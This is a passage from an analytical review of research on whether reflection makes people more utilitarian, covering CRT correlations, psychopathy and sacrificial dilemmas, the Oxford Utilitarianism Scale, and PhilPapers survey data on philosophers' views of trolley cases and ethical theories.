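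Royzman, Landy and Leeman (2015), in *Are thoughtful people more utilitarian?*, ran two studies that distinguished judging a sacrifice permissible from judging it required. People with higher CRT scores were more likely to say that the sacrifice was permissible but optional (correlations of 0.17 and 0.29). They were not more likely to say that it was required (−0.03 and −0.13) or more willing to carry it out themselves. A later reanalysis of data from Piazza and Sousa showed the same pattern. People who fell for the CRT's trick answers were more likely to say that acts such as lying and torture are always wrong, but CRT scores were unrelated to saying that such acts are obligatory when they do more good than harm.

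These findings undermine the usual interpretation more than any doubt about the size of the correlation does. If reflection led people to utilitarianism, the most reflective should say that the bystander has to act. Royzman and his co-authors think instead that reflective people see several sides of a problem and so hesitate to rule out either option. Reflection would then make people less likely to hold strict moral views of any kind, including strict utilitarian ones.

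Gouiran and Cova doubt that seeing more sides of an issue fully explains how reflective people judge, because reflective people also seem more tolerant when an issue has only one side. They measured this tolerance, which they call moral leniency, by asking people how wrong ten minor offences were, such as leaving a dog's mess in a park because fetching a bag would take too long. In a sample of 455, people who did better on the CRT and the logic problems were slightly more lenient (correlations of 0.10 and 0.15). They were also more tolerant of odd but harmless acts. Royzman, Landy and Goodwin (2014), in *Are good reasoners more incest-friendly?*, had already linked CRT scores to which violations of social norms people consider morally wrong.

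The same 455 people judged someone who buys a house instead of giving the money to charity, and someone who won't enter a burning building to rescue the people inside. Utilitarians can be very demanding about such cases and condemn choices that a lenient person would excuse. Reflective people condemned these choices slightly less than others did (−0.14 for the CRT and −0.16 for logic). This supports the leniency explanation and is the opposite of what we would expect if reflection made people more consequentialist.

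Gouiran and Cova used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the link between reflectiveness and moral answers leniency explains. They estimated how much more lenient reflective people are, then how strongly leniency predicts moral answers among people who are equally reflective. Multiplying the two gives the indirect effect, the part of the link that could run through leniency. They couldn't apply this to ordinary sacrificial dilemmas in the sample of 455, because reflectiveness didn't predict those answers. In the sample of 428, the total link between reflectiveness and U was 0.467 and the indirect effect was 0.066, so leniency accounts for roughly a seventh of the link at most. The share was similar for harmless offences and demanding cases, at about 15%.

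Leniency may account for less than estimated, because the method assumes that reflectiveness produces leniency and that leniency produces the answers. If something else made people both lenient and inclined towards certain answers, the analysis would still show an indirect effect. Leniency also seems to have worked differently than expected in the sample of 428. It should make people more likely to call a useful sacrifice permissible, but lenient people were not significantly more likely to do so (0.08, among the 192 people who answered that question). They had a higher U because they approved of fewer pointless harms. Leniency therefore explains reflective people's views about charity and harmless offences better than their views about trolley problems.

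### What else reflective people have in common

A correlation can't show whether reflection changed anyone's mind. Reflective people also differ from others in education, religion, politics and personality, any of which might shape their moral views. Royzman and his co-authors found that the link between scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) and calling a sacrifice optional remained after they adjusted for age, sex, mood, education and the wish to look good, so schooling alone is unlikely to explain it.

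Religion is a more plausible explanation. Baron and colleagues asked 96 people whether morality comes from God and lies beyond human understanding. After correction for measurement error, this belief correlated at −0.82 with open-minded thinking and at −0.81 with agreement with utilitarian principles. If this belief were the only reason open-minded people are more utilitarian, open-minded thinking and agreement with utilitarian principles should correlate at 0.82 × 0.81, or about 0.66. The actual correlation was 0.68.

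The match is impressive, but it doesn't show that religion comes first. Someone might reflect on her faith, lose it, and become more utilitarian as a result. Adjusting for religion would then hide a real effect of reflection. The questionnaires also overlap, because the belief that thinking can't settle moral questions is partly a belief about how much thinking is worthwhile. Politics raises the same problem. Gouiran and Cova point out that liberals tend to be both more reflective and less moralistic than conservatives.

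Byrd (2025), in *Reflection-Philosophy Order Effects and Correlations Across Samples*, gave people from four sources a reflection test and ten philosophical thought experiments in varying order. Taking the test first didn't change their philosophical answers, but answering the philosophical questions first improved their test scores. Arguing about trolley problems may therefore make people more reflective.

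Simpson did find some evidence that reflection has an effect, since telling people to rely on reason raised U in two of his studies. However, participants could also infer from such an instruction what the experimenter expects. Better evidence would come from following the same people for years to see whether those who become more reflective also change their moral views. Some of the people Patil and his colleagues wrote to in 2017 had judged the dilemmas more than a decade earlier, but nobody asked them to do so again.

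## Whether approving a sacrifice shows concern for the greater good

Even if reflection makes people slightly more willing to approve a sacrifice, it may not make them care more about the people who are saved. A utilitarian who would push the man in Footbridge gives the same answer as someone who just doesn't mind killing much, but the two would probably behave very differently if they had to make a sacrifice themselves to save the five.

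Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2014), in *‘Utilitarian’ judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern*, point out that even a complete egoist resembles a utilitarian in some ways. Both weigh harms against benefits, and both regard many ordinary moral rules as conventions worth following only when doing so is beneficial. They differ in whose harms and benefits they count.

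### Callousness and approval

Bartels and Pizarro (2011), in *The Mismeasure of Morals*, gave 208 students 14 dilemmas resembling Footbridge and three personality questionnaires. One measured psychopathy as a matter of degree, not as a diagnosis. People who score high on it have little empathy, treat others callously and seek thrills, and tend to agree with statements such as "I like to see fist-fights". Another measured Machiavellianism, a cynical and manipulative attitude to other people, and the third measured how meaningless people found life. Higher scores on all three were associated with more approval of the sacrifices, with correlations of 0.38 for psychopathy, 0.35 for Machiavellianism and 0.21 for finding life meaningless. Psychopathy and Machiavellianism each still predicted approval when Bartels and Pizarro adjusted for the other, for sex and for the wish to look good, but finding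 life meaningless did not.

Bartels and Pizarro were criticising psychologists who treat refusing a sacrifice as an error. By that standard, the students who got the most answers right were also the most callous and manipulative. Bartels and Pizarro conclude that people can approve a sacrifice because they have deliberated or because they have a weak aversion to causing death. For example, they imagine a man who likes the idea of pushing someone off a bridge whether or not it saves anybody. He would give the same answer as a convinced utilitarian. They don't infer that utilitarianism is false, because a theory's truth doesn't depend on the character of the people who accept it.

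The correlation of 0.38 for psychopathy is unusually high. Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, pooled 17 samples of people who judged sacrificial dilemmas and found an average of 0.16. If that is right, someone with above-average psychopathy has about a 55% chance of being more approving than average. Even the average of 0.16 may be inflated. When Marshall and her colleagues combined results from the dilemmas with results from another kind of moral reasoning test, published studies averaged 0.18 and unpublished ones 0.03, although the gap was just short of significance (*p* = 0.06). Studies of offenders found different correlations, 0.02 in a sample of 32 and 0.33 in a sample of 48.

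However, one of the 17 correlations that Marshall and colleagues averaged seems to have the wrong sign. In the last of four studies by Kahane and colleagues, psychopathy correlated at −0.33 with how *wrong* people thought the sacrifices were, so more psychopathic people approved more. Marshall and colleagues list this as a correlation of −0.33 with approval. Reversing the sign would raise their average to about 0.20, which is still small but about twice the average correlation between CRT scores and approval (about 0.09). Callousness probably predicts pro-sacrifice answers at least as well as reflectiveness does.

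### Looking for impartial concern

Even if callous people approve of more sacrifices, other people may approve out of concern for the greater good. Kahane and colleagues therefore tested whether people who approve of sacrifices also show such concern elsewhere. They ran four online studies with American participants. The table shows the main results. A positive correlation means that people who approved of more sacrifices tended to score higher on the measure. For the fourth study, the correlations are based on ratings of how wrong the sacrifices were, so their signs are reversed.

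| Study | People | Measure | Correlation with approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 194 | Psychopathy | 0.29 |
| 1 | 194 | Lenience about misconduct at work | 0.25 |
| 2 | 283 | Psychopathy | 0.22 |
| 2 | 283 | Giving away an imaginary bonus | −0.12 |
| 2 | 283 | Identifying with all of humanity | −0.10 |
| 2 | 283 | Believing that only self-interested acts are rational | 0.16 |
| 3 | 190 | Psychopathy | −0.05 |
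| 3 | 190 | Thinking the well-off should help distant and future people | 0.01 |
| 4 | 232 | Psychopathy | 0.33 |
| 4 | 232 | Putting the greater good before self, family and country | 0.03 |
| 4 | 232 | Giving away real money | 0.10 |

In the first study, people judged six pieces of misconduct, such as an underpaid executive padding his expenses by about $3,000 a year. Those who approved of more sacrifices were also more lenient about the misconduct. It is hard to see how padding expenses serves the greater good, though Kahane and his colleagues acknowledge that a utilitarian might take conventional rules about property lightly. Psychopathy didn't fully explain the link, so some of it may come from a general leniency like the one Gouiran and Cova found among reflective people.

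In the second study, people imagined getting a $100 bonus at work. They could give any part of it to a charity for people in poor countries, and their employer would double the gift. People who approved of more sacrifices said they would give slightly less. They were also slightly more likely to agree that an action isn't rational unless it serves one's own interests.

However, in half of the study's eight dilemmas, the sacrifice would also save the participant's own life. In the crying baby dilemma, for example, the parent is also hiding from the soldiers. Approval was higher for these self-serving sacrifices (about 50%) than for those that would save only other people (about 40%). The links with selfishness also came mainly from the self-serving sacrifices. Approval of them correlated at −0.18 with giving and 0.19 with egoism. For the other sacrifices, the correlations were −0.04 and 0.09,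 and neither was significant. The study therefore shows that selfish people are more willing than others to approve of a sacrifice that would benefit them, which is less surprising than a link between selfishness and pushing the man to save five strangers.

The third study provides better evidence, because it used only dilemmas in which other people benefit. Kahane and his colleagues wrote four questions based on the work of utilitarian philosophers. They asked, for example, whether well-off people in the West must help the poor abroad, and whether people today should give things up for future generations. The answers correlated at 0.49 with how much of the imaginary bonus people would give away, so the questions seem to measure a real concern. But the answers were unrelated to approval of sacrifices in the dilemmas.

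Someone with utilitarian leanings might still deny a duty to give to the poor abroad because she thinks foreign aid doesn't work. In the fourth study, the researchers therefore told participants that the impartial choice in each story would do more good. In one story, a man can save either his mother or an important peace negotiator. In another, a charity that works abroad would save more lives than one in the donor's own country. Again, people who approved of more sacrifices were no more likely to favour the greater good overall. Participants could also give away part of a real bonus of up to $1, but this test was uninformative. The average gift was 36 cents, 41% gave nothing, and the amount given was unrelated to anything else the study measured, including participants' own views about charity.

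The one exception to the lack of a link was that people who approved of more sacrifices were slightly more willing to put the greater good before their family or country (a correlation of 0.16), but this link was no longer significant after adjusting for psychopathy. More psychopathic people also favoured the greater good in these stories, presumably because they are less attached to their families. So a person may choose to save a peace negotiator instead of his mother out of indifference to her rather than concern for the people the negotiator could save.

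Combining the main results of the third and fourth studies gives a correlation of about 0.02 between approving of sacrifices and impartial moral views, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.08 to 0.12. That rules out a strong link, but not one as weak as the link between CRT scores and approval.

### The reply from process dissociation

Conway, Goldstein-Greenwood and colleagues, including Greene, replied to Kahane and his colleagues with seven studies in *Sacrificial utilitarian judgments do reflect concern for the greater good* (2018). Part of their reply is that they use "utilitarian" in Greene's loose sense, in which even a psychopath can make a utilitarian judgment. This usage is consistent, but it implies nothing about motives.

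The other part of the reply is more informative. They analysed answers to dilemmas in the ordinary way and got many of the same results as Kahane and his colleagues. They then used process dissociation to separate sensitivity to outcomes (U) from rejection of harm (D). Antisocial traits were associated with lower D, but not with higher U. In a debate with Kahane in *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium*, Conway adds that people with these traits also score somewhat lower on U, though the difference is smaller than for D. People who are strongly convinced that harm is wrong, or who hate to see others suffer, score higher on both U and D.

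Ordinary answers can hide these differences, as an example with invented numbers shows. A typical person with a U of 0.40 and a D of 0.80 would approve of 52% of the sacrifices that do some good and 12% of the pointless ones. A callous person with a U of 0.35 and a D of 0.60 would approve of 61% of the useful sacrifices and 26% of the pointless ones. In an ordinary experiment he would look more utilitarian than the typical person, although outcomes influence him less. A conscientious person with a U of 0.50 and a D of 0.96 would also approve of 52% of the useful sacrifices, but only 2% of the pointless ones.

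*Norm conflicts and morality* (Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer, 2026) summarises several studies that used the CNI model and found much the same. More psychopathic people were less reluctant to sacrifice a life, and they also cared less whether the benefits of the sacrifice outweighed the costs.

These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that callous people approve because they care about the five. They also support Conway and his colleagues' argument that approving a sacrifice is not mainly a sign of antisocial tendencies. Many people who approve care about minimising harm, and even a correlation of 0.20 with psychopathy would leave 96% of the variation in approval unexplained.

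Conway and his colleagues also report data from 273 people with a master's degree or doctorate in philosophy. Those who called themselves consequentialists approved of sacrifices more often than deontologists and virtue ethicists did, so at least among philosophers, people's answers are related to their moral theories. But we can't infer that other people who approve are consequentialists, and Conway himself calls that inference a non sequitur. Suppose 5% of the public are utilitarians who would all push the man, and 30% of everyone else would push him for other reasons. Then only about one in seven people who would push him would be utilitarians.

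U isn't a measure of impartial concern either, because the person sacrificed in these dilemmas is always someone else. A person could have the highest possible U without giving to charity. Conway et al. (2024), in *Is it fair to kill one to save five*, say that U and D describe patterns in people's answers, not their philosophical commitments. Conway and Kahane agree that willingness to push the man is little or no evidence of willingness to give up one's own income or life for others.

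The more modest claim in the critique therefore still stands: approving of a sacrifice is not a sign of equal concern for everyone. Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer describe a position between the two sides, on which people who approve do want to minimise harm in the case in front of them but are not generally altruistic towards strangers. This fits the evidence better than either extreme. Someone can see that five deaths are worse than one, and act on that in an emergency, without being especially benevolent or thinking that he owes distant strangers any of his money.

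### Instrumental harm and impartial beneficence

*Switching Tracks?* (Everett and Kahane, 2020) argues that sacrificial dilemmas involve only one of the conflicts between utilitarianism and common-sense morality. *Beyond Sacrificial Harm* (Kahane, Everett and colleagues, 2017) had already proposed measuring two attitudes separately. Instrumental harm is willingness to harm some people as a means to a greater good. Impartial beneficence is equal concern for everyone's well-being, even when that leaves oneself worse off.

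People react very differently to two of Peter Singer's views. His arguments about charity helped inspire effective altruism, the movement to find and support the most effective ways of helping others. He also holds that it is sometimes right to kill a severely disabled baby. In 2017, disability activists who objected to that view stopped him from speaking by video link to a student club in Canada that promoted effective altruism.

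Impartial beneficence requires far more than ordinary generosity. Kahane and his colleagues report that the median British donation to charity was £168 a year, when the median salary was about £27,000. Many effective altruists pledge at least 10% of their income. On the median salary that would be £2,700, about sixteen times the median donation, and a strict utilitarian would ask for more.

The Oxford Utilitarianism Scale measures two attitudes, impartial beneficence and instrumental harm, using nine statements that people rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Five are about impartial beneficence, such as the claim that you must give up your own leg if that is the only way to save someone else's life in an emergency. Four are about instrumental harm, such as the claim that it is right to harm an innocent person when that is necessary to help several others. The scale doesn't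 simply ask people whether they accept utilitarianism, because many like the idea of promoting everyone's happiness until they see what it implies. People who endorse utilitarian principles in the abstract also don't tend to reject the opposing deontological ones.

In the general public, the two attitudes were independent. People who scored higher on impartial beneficence had more empathy, identified more with humanity as a whole and cared more about future generations. People who scored higher on instrumental harm scored lower on all three and higher on psychopathy. Religious people scored higher on impartial beneficence. Adding the two scores together would therefore combine attitudes that tend to be held by different kinds of people.

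Among moral philosophers, however, the two attitudes were closely associated. Perhaps studying ethical theory leads people who accept one part of utilitarianism to accept the other for the sake of consistency. If so, years of reflection might connect the two attitudes even if a few minutes' thought would not. But people who already hold both attitudes may also be more likely to become philosophers. A survey taken at one time can't distinguish these explanations.

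The scale also has a weakness for research on reflection. In the statement about the leg, the sacrifice is *required*, while in the one about harming an innocent person, the harm is only described as right. Royzman and his colleagues found that reflective people seem more willing than others to call a choice permissible but optional. They might therefore disagree that anyone has to give up a leg, even if they admire that sacrifice and might make it themselves.

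### Whether reflection makes people more impartial

Most experiments on mental effort can't show whether reflection makes people more impartial, because they measured only approval of sacrifices. In *Priming intuition disfavors instrumental harm but not impartial beneficence*, Capraro, Everett and Earp used the Oxford scale to measure both attitudes in three online studies with 970 people in total. Participants read a short passage saying either that many people believe emotion or intuition leads to good decisions, or that many believe reason does. They then rated the scale's nine statements and were told to rely on whichever the passage had praised. The table shows the average ratings.

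| Study | People | Instrumental harm, intuition | Instrumental harm, reason | Impartial beneficence, intuition | Impartial beneficence, reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 263 | 3.54 | 4.27 | 4.14 | 4.02 |
| 2 | 246 | 4.00 | 4.45 | 4.23 | 4.36 |
| 3 | 461 | 3.82 | 4.28 | 4.29 | 4.28 |

In all three studies by Capraro and his colleagues, people who were told to rely on reason accepted more instrumental harm but were no more impartial. When the researchers compared these two effects directly, the difference was clear in the first and third studies but not quite significant in the second (*p* = 0.076).

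Averaged across the studies, relying on reason raised acceptance of instrumental harm by about 0.36 standard deviations. The effect on impartial beneficence was almost exactly zero, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.13 to 0.13. The studies had no neutral group, so it is unclear whether the passage about reason made people accept more harm or the passage about intuition made them accept less.

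The effect on instrumental harm is about six times the average of 0.06 in the 2024 meta-analysis of experiments on mental effort. The passages may have been unusually effective at changing how people think, but it seems more likely that participants could infer from them what the experimenters expected, as they often can from instructions to think carefully. Participants would find it much harder to guess how reasoning is supposed to affect their answer about giving up a leg, so such guessing could explain both the large effect on instrumental harm and the lack of one on impartial beneficence.

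Capraro and colleagues acknowledge this problem but reply that similar passages have had much the same effects as time pressure and cognitive load. That reply is weaker now that meta-analyses have found small effects for those methods.

Kahane gives a different reason to doubt that effort leads to impartial concern. If approving of a sacrifice takes effort, that may be because people have to overcome a strong feeling against it. But a selfish person might need the same kind of effort to walk away from a train wreck despite an urge to help. Evidence that effort makes people more tolerant of harm would therefore not show that it makes them more concerned about everyone's good. Even if every experiment had confirmed Greene's prediction about Footbridge, we would still need separate evidence about impartial beneficence.

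Evidence from other moral disputes is mixed. In 2021, François Jaquet and Florian Cova tested whether the dual-process model also applies to disputes about harmless taboo violations, the difference between acting and failing to act, duties to help others, and the justification of punishment. They found strong support for the model in the dispute about taboo violations, but only partial support in the one about duties to help. Some of their participants judged people who declined to make a sacrifice that would have helped others, such as giving most of their fortune to charity. Gouiran and Cova report that the participants who scored higher on the CRT and on logic problems were less likely to condemn the refusal, and that they found the same pattern in their own later study.

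Studies of behaviour don't clearly link reflection to generosity either. Gouiran and Cova cite research in which people with higher CRT scores were less likely to make great sacrifices to help others, and experiments in which encouraging people to reflect made them cooperate less. These results suggest it isn't simply that reflective people demand more of themselves than of others.

Simpson provides the best evidence that approving a sacrifice can show concern for the greater good. He studied dilemmas in which people could sacrifice themselves, as well as the usual kind in which they sacrifice someone else. He used process dissociation to separate a utilitarian tendency in self-sacrifice from general altruism. People with higher CRT scores showed more of this tendency, as did people he told to rely on reason. If reflection only made people more tolerant of harming others, it should have affected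 only their willingness to sacrifice someone else.

Simpson also had participants play a public goods game, in which each player decides how much money to put into a pot that benefits the whole group. People with stronger utilitarian tendencies gave more, whether he measured those tendencies with self-sacrifice or with the sacrifice of others. This supports Conway's view that sensitivity to outcomes is a genuine moral concern, though helping one's own group is much less demanding than treating distant strangers as equals.

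Simpson and Capraro could both be right. If Simpson's measure works like U, it depends on how much more willing people are to sacrifice themselves when it would do some good than when it wouldn't. People could therefore score higher just by refusing to make pointless sacrifices. Reflection might then make people choosier about when to sacrifice themselves without making them think they owe strangers more.

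## What professional philosophers believe

Surveys provide little evidence that many professional philosophers are consequentialists, or that specialists in ethics are especially likely to be. Both would be expected if long reflection leads to consequentialism, because philosophers have spent years on questions that participants in most experiments consider for a minute or two.

### The 2020 PhilPapers Survey

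PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical writing, surveyed philosophers in 2009 and again in 2020. The second survey invited 7,685 philosophers, mostly from departments in English-speaking countries, and 1,785 (23%) completed it. For each question, they could accept a view, lean towards it, endorse several views or write in their own.

PhilPapers' *Survey Results* counts the answers in two ways. One figure includes everyone who accepted or leaned towards a view, and the other excludes those who also endorsed a different view.

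| View in normative ethics | Several answers allowed | Single answers only |
|---|---|---|
| Virtue ethics | 37.0% | 25.0% |
| Deontology | 32.1% | 19.7% |
| Consequentialism | 30.6% | 21.4% |

Consequentialism ranks last when the count includes philosophers who favoured more than one view, and second when it excludes them. The ranking changes because about 39% of those who favoured deontology also favoured another view, compared with 30% of those who favoured consequentialism. On either count, most philosophers are not consequentialists.

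The low response rate probably doesn't change this. Adjusting for respondents' gender and field lowers the share favoring consequentialism by about one percentage point and raises the share favoring virtue ethics by about two. Still, no adjustment can rule out that philosophers who finish a long survey think differently from those who don't respond.

A more basic problem is that the three theories don't cover every position. Bourget and Chalmers accept in *Editors' thoughts* a common complaint that the survey's options were often neither exclusive nor exhaustive. A philosopher who thinks that outcomes and rights both matter, and that no formula determines how much weight each should get, could reasonably have chosen two options or none.

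### Philosophers and the public on the trolley cases

The survey also included questions about what one ought to do in Switch and Footbridge. In Switch, 63.4% said to turn the trolley and 13.3% said not to. In Footbridge, 22.0% said to push the man and 56.0% said not to. In each case, more than a fifth gave some other answer. Some of them may have thought either choice was permissible, a view that didn't clearly fit a question about what one *ought* to do.

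Philosophers who favoured consequentialism were more likely to say "push", with a correlation of 0.42. Conway and colleagues found a similar link in their own sample of philosophers. The link is much stronger than the one between reflectiveness and approval of sacrifices in the general public, but far from perfect. In total, 532 respondents favoured consequentialism and only 382 favoured pushing, so at least a quarter of those sympathetic to the theory did not say that one ought to push. They may think the world would go worse overall if people felt free to push strangers off bridges.

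How philosophers compare with the public depends on which sample of the public we use. The largest study, published by Edmond Awad and his colleagues in 2020, had 70,000 participants in 42 countries. On average across countries, 81% approved of the sacrifice in Switch and 51% in Footbridge. Among philosophers who chose one of the two main answers, 83% would turn the trolley and 28% would push. Philosophers therefore seem to agree with the public about Switch but to be much less willing to push.

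Other samples of the public are less willing to push than Awad's. In the trap-door study that Caviola and Greene describe, 31% approved, and in the experiment by Tinghög and colleagues, 15% to 25% did. Awad's participants were volunteers on a website and may not be typical. Wording also matters, because many experiments ask only whether the sacrifice is acceptable, which is easier to agree to than the claim that one ought to push.

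Schwitzgebel and Cushman made a fairer comparison in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015) by giving the same questions to 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Participants rated actions from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). The philosophers judged pushing the man and turning the trolley slightly less harshly, by less than 0.2 standard deviations in each case. The two groups did not differ significantly on dropping the man through a trap door. If training in philosophy makes people more favourable to such sacrifices, it does so only slightly.

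### Changes between 2009 and 2020

Some philosophers answered both PhilPapers surveys, which were eleven years apart. Among them, the share endorsing consequentialism fell by 5.7 percentage points, while deontology fell by 2.0 and virtue ethics rose by 2.7, an average change of −1.7. PhilPapers measures shifts in opinion by swing, which is the change in an answer's share minus the average change across all the answers to that question. The swing for consequentialism was therefore −5.7 − (−1.7) = −4.0. Subtracting the average helps because the 2020 survey made it easier to endorse several views, which tended to lower the share of people endorsing just one.

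| Answer, among people who took both surveys | 2009 | 2020 | Swing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtue ethics | 16.0% | 18.7% | +4.4 |
| Deontology | 22.8% | 20.8% | −0.4 |
| Consequentialism | 29.4% | 23.7% | −4.0 |
| Turn the trolley | 74.8% | 67.4% | −5.9 |
| Don't turn the trolley | 6.2% | 10.7% | +5.9 |

These percentages fit a group of 337 people, in which the number who endorsed only consequentialism fell from 99 to 80. That is a small number of people, and some philosophers who are torn between theories will answer differently on different days. If three in ten changed their answer for no particular reason, chance alone would often produce a swing of 2 percentage points and occasionally one of 4. The swings for virtue ethics and consequentialism were also among the ten largest on the thirty questions that both surveys asked, and the largest of many results are usually partly due to chance.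 Across similar departments in the two years, regardless of who worked there, the swing against consequentialism was only half a percentage point.

The swing against turning the trolley is harder to attribute to chance, but a change in the survey could explain it. The 2020 survey added a question about Footbridge, and philosophers who saw it first were less willing to turn the trolley in Switch. Leaving out other answers, about 78% of them would turn it, compared with 89% of those who saw Switch first. (One published table swaps these two columns, as a breakdown of the same data shows.) If half of the 337 saw Footbridge first, the new question would have lowered the group's approval of turning the trolley by about 6 points. With other answers again left out, their approval fell from 92% to 86%, so they may not have changed their minds about Switch.

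Still, these people had eleven more years to think, and they show no sign of moving towards consequentialism. Most of their swings on other questions were under 2 points, so philosophers as a group don't seem to change their views much once they have a career. If reflection does lead people to consequentialism, it presumably mostly does so earlier.

### Specialists in ethics

Specialists in normative ethics, the study of what makes acts right or wrong, have presumably thought about these theories more than other philosophers have. The table shows where their answers differed significantly from those of other philosophers in 2020. It leaves out people who gave some other answer but includes those who endorsed several views.

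| Answer | Specialists in normative ethics | Other philosophers |
|---|---|---|
| Deontology | 48.7% | 37.2% |
| Turn the trolley | 87.8% | 82.1% |
| Push the man | 24.2% | 29.4% |

Specialists were more sympathetic to deontology but did not clearly differ in their sympathy for consequentialism. They were also more willing to turn the trolley but less willing to push the man. A general tolerance of sacrifice, or a general aversion to it, would have shifted both figures in the same direction. The specialists instead distinguished more sharply between the two cases, as people would if they took seriously the difference between killing as a means and killing as a side effect.

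The differences on the trolley cases are only 5 or 6 points, and the survey tested many such differences, so either could be due to chance. The difference on deontology is larger. All three differences are hard to reconcile with the idea that knowing the arguments better makes people think of Footbridge as another version of Switch.

### Order and framing

Philosophers' answers are weaker evidence of where reflection leads because irrelevant details affect them. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found that the order of the cases affected philosophers about as much as it affected other people. When philosophers saw a case like Footbridge before a case like Switch, 73% of them gave the two cases the same moral rating, compared with 54% when they saw the case like Switch first.

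The order in which the philosophers saw the cases even affected the principles they accepted. According to the doctrine of double effect, it is worse to kill someone as a means of saving others than as a side effect of saving them. Of the philosophers who saw the case like Switch first, 62% later endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who saw it second. Some of them apparently chose a principle to fit the judgments they had just made.

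In 2015, Schwitzgebel and Cushman tried to eliminate these effects. They told half the participants to consider arguments on both sides and imagine other versions of each case, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. These participants spent a median of 98 seconds on the first case, while the others spent 49. But the order of the cases affected both groups equally. Across all participants, 24% rated pushing the man and turning the trolley as equally bad or good when Switch came first, compared with 45% when it came second.

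Schwitzgebel and Cushman also tested the effect of wording. In one story, a disease will kill 800 people unless somebody acts. One programme would save 200 for certain, and the other has a one-in-four chance of saving everyone but would otherwise save no one. On average, both save 200. Among philosophers whose first story described the options by how many people would be saved, 32% chose the gamble. Among those whose first story described them by how many would die, 79% did. The figures for other academics were 43% and 83%, so the wording affected philosophers at least as much.

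Philosophers who called themselves experts on these issues, or said they already had stable opinions about them, were just as easily swayed. Among professors specialising in ethics, 26% rated the two trolley cases equally when Switch came first and 56% when it came second. The shift for other philosophers was smaller, from 42% to 52%, but the ethics group had only 99 people and the difference between the two shifts was not quite significant. This time, the order of the cases had no significant effect on philosophers' endorsement of the doctrine of double effect.

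The instructions to reflect didn't reduce the order effects, but they did change people's judgments. Participants told to reflect judged pushing the man about 0.2 standard deviations more harshly than the others, and dropping him through a trap door about 0.4 more harshly. Their ratings of Switch didn't significantly change. As a result, only 39% of the participants told to reflect rated the two cases in their pair equally, compared with 54% of the others. These results are the opposite of what Greene's original model predicts, and they come from about 1,400 people, far more than in most experiments on mental effort. They also resemble the finding by Ng and colleagues that thinking about reasons makes people more sensitive to moral norms. But asking people to imagine variations on a case may itself encourage them to look for differences between cases, so other kinds of reflection might not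 have the same effect.

### Whether expertise protects philosophers

Many philosophers have defended their intuitions as expert judgments. Mathematicians and lawyers make fewer mistakes in their own fields than laypeople do, so moral philosophers may also be better at judging thought experiments. Horvath and Wiegmann, in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, tested this defence with five ways of framing a moral question. In one story, a man on a pier can make a noise to lure a shark away from five swimmers, but the shark will then kill a fisherman. Some participants read that the noise would result in the five being saved, and others that it would result in the fisherman being killed.

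Across the five stories, framing affected both groups. The effect was smaller for moral philosophers than for laypeople, but the difference was not significant. The shark story's wording significantly affected only the laypeople, which Horvath and Wiegmann count as a real advantage for the philosophers. That interpretation is a little generous, because an effect can be significant in one group and not in another even when the groups hardly differ. The philosophers were still affected by the famous framing of outcomes as lives saved or lives lost. Horvath and Wiegmann conclude that expertise may help with some biases and not others, and that only experiments can show which.

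Zachary Horne and Jonathan Livengood argue that order effects may be reasonable, because seeing one case can teach people something relevant to the next. They add that order also affects what people see and hear, and nobody concludes that we should stop trusting our senses. Schwitzgebel replies that professional philosophers are unlikely to learn anything new about trolley problems from a short questionnaire. He agrees that some order effects are harmless, but thinks these are large enough to matter.

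Regina Rini raised a different puzzle. Someone who has taught the trolley problem for years should remember what she thinks, and the order of the questions can't change a memory. Perhaps the philosophers whose answers shifted had never settled on a view, in which case their shifts wouldn't cast doubt on the views of colleagues who had. To check this, Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked people in 2015 whether their opinions were already stable. Rini responds that people may call an opinion stable without meaning that they always react to a case the same way, and that philosophers may be reluctant to admit that their views are unstable.

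Rini is right that the results don't show that every philosopher is easily swayed. In the 2020 survey, the order of the questions changed the share of philosophers who would turn the trolley by about 12 percentage points, so most of them would probably have given the same answer either way. But it is hard to tell which ones, and self-reports have not helped so far.

The order effect also shows that wanting to be consistent doesn't always favour consequentialism. Among philosophers in the survey who wouldn't push the man, 33% also refused to turn the trolley if they had seen Footbridge first, compared with about 16% if they had seen it second. After refusing to push, some apparently felt that they should refuse to turn the trolley too, to be consistent.

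Philosophers' views about moral theories seem more stable. The survey found no significant order effect between the Footbridge question and the one about normative ethics, so the roughly even split between the three theories is better evidence of what philosophers think than their answers about trolleys are.

### Selection, training, fashion and argument

Even stable views may not be the result of reflection. People may become philosophers, or specialise in ethics, because of views they already hold. In another part of the 2020 survey, of the specialists in philosophy of religion who gave a definite answer, 78% believed in God, compared with 17% of other philosophers. Studying the arguments may have converted a few of them, but it is more likely that believers tend to choose the subject. People with strong feelings about rights may be drawn to normative ethics in the same way. Philosophers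 also score higher than other people on the Cognitive Reflection Test, according to research that Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite. This could be a result of their training or a reason they chose philosophy.

It is hard to tell whether philosophers' views reflect training or fashion, since students learn both arguments and attitudes from their teachers. Philosophers working in the United States were slightly less favourable to consequentialism than those elsewhere (a correlation of −0.13). They read much the same arguments as their colleagues abroad, so the difference probably has more to do with who teaches and hires them. Views also vary by field, with specialists in ancient philosophy leaning towards virtue ethics, philosophers of law towards deontology and philosophers of science towards consequentialism. Each group may have absorbed the outlook of the authors it reads, or chosen those authors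 because it already shared their outlook.

To isolate the effect of argument, researchers would need to follow people from before their first philosophy class. Experiments with ethics classes show that a good argument can change students' opinions, but they follow the students for weeks rather than decades. The survey also has no comparable figure for the public. If only 5% of people outside philosophy accepted consequentialism as a theory, the 31% share among philosophers might mean that studying philosophy makes people much more likely to accept it. The survey does show that a career in philosophy doesn't usually end in consequentialism. The profession remains divided, and its specialists in ethics, if anything, lean away from the theory.

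### Eating animals

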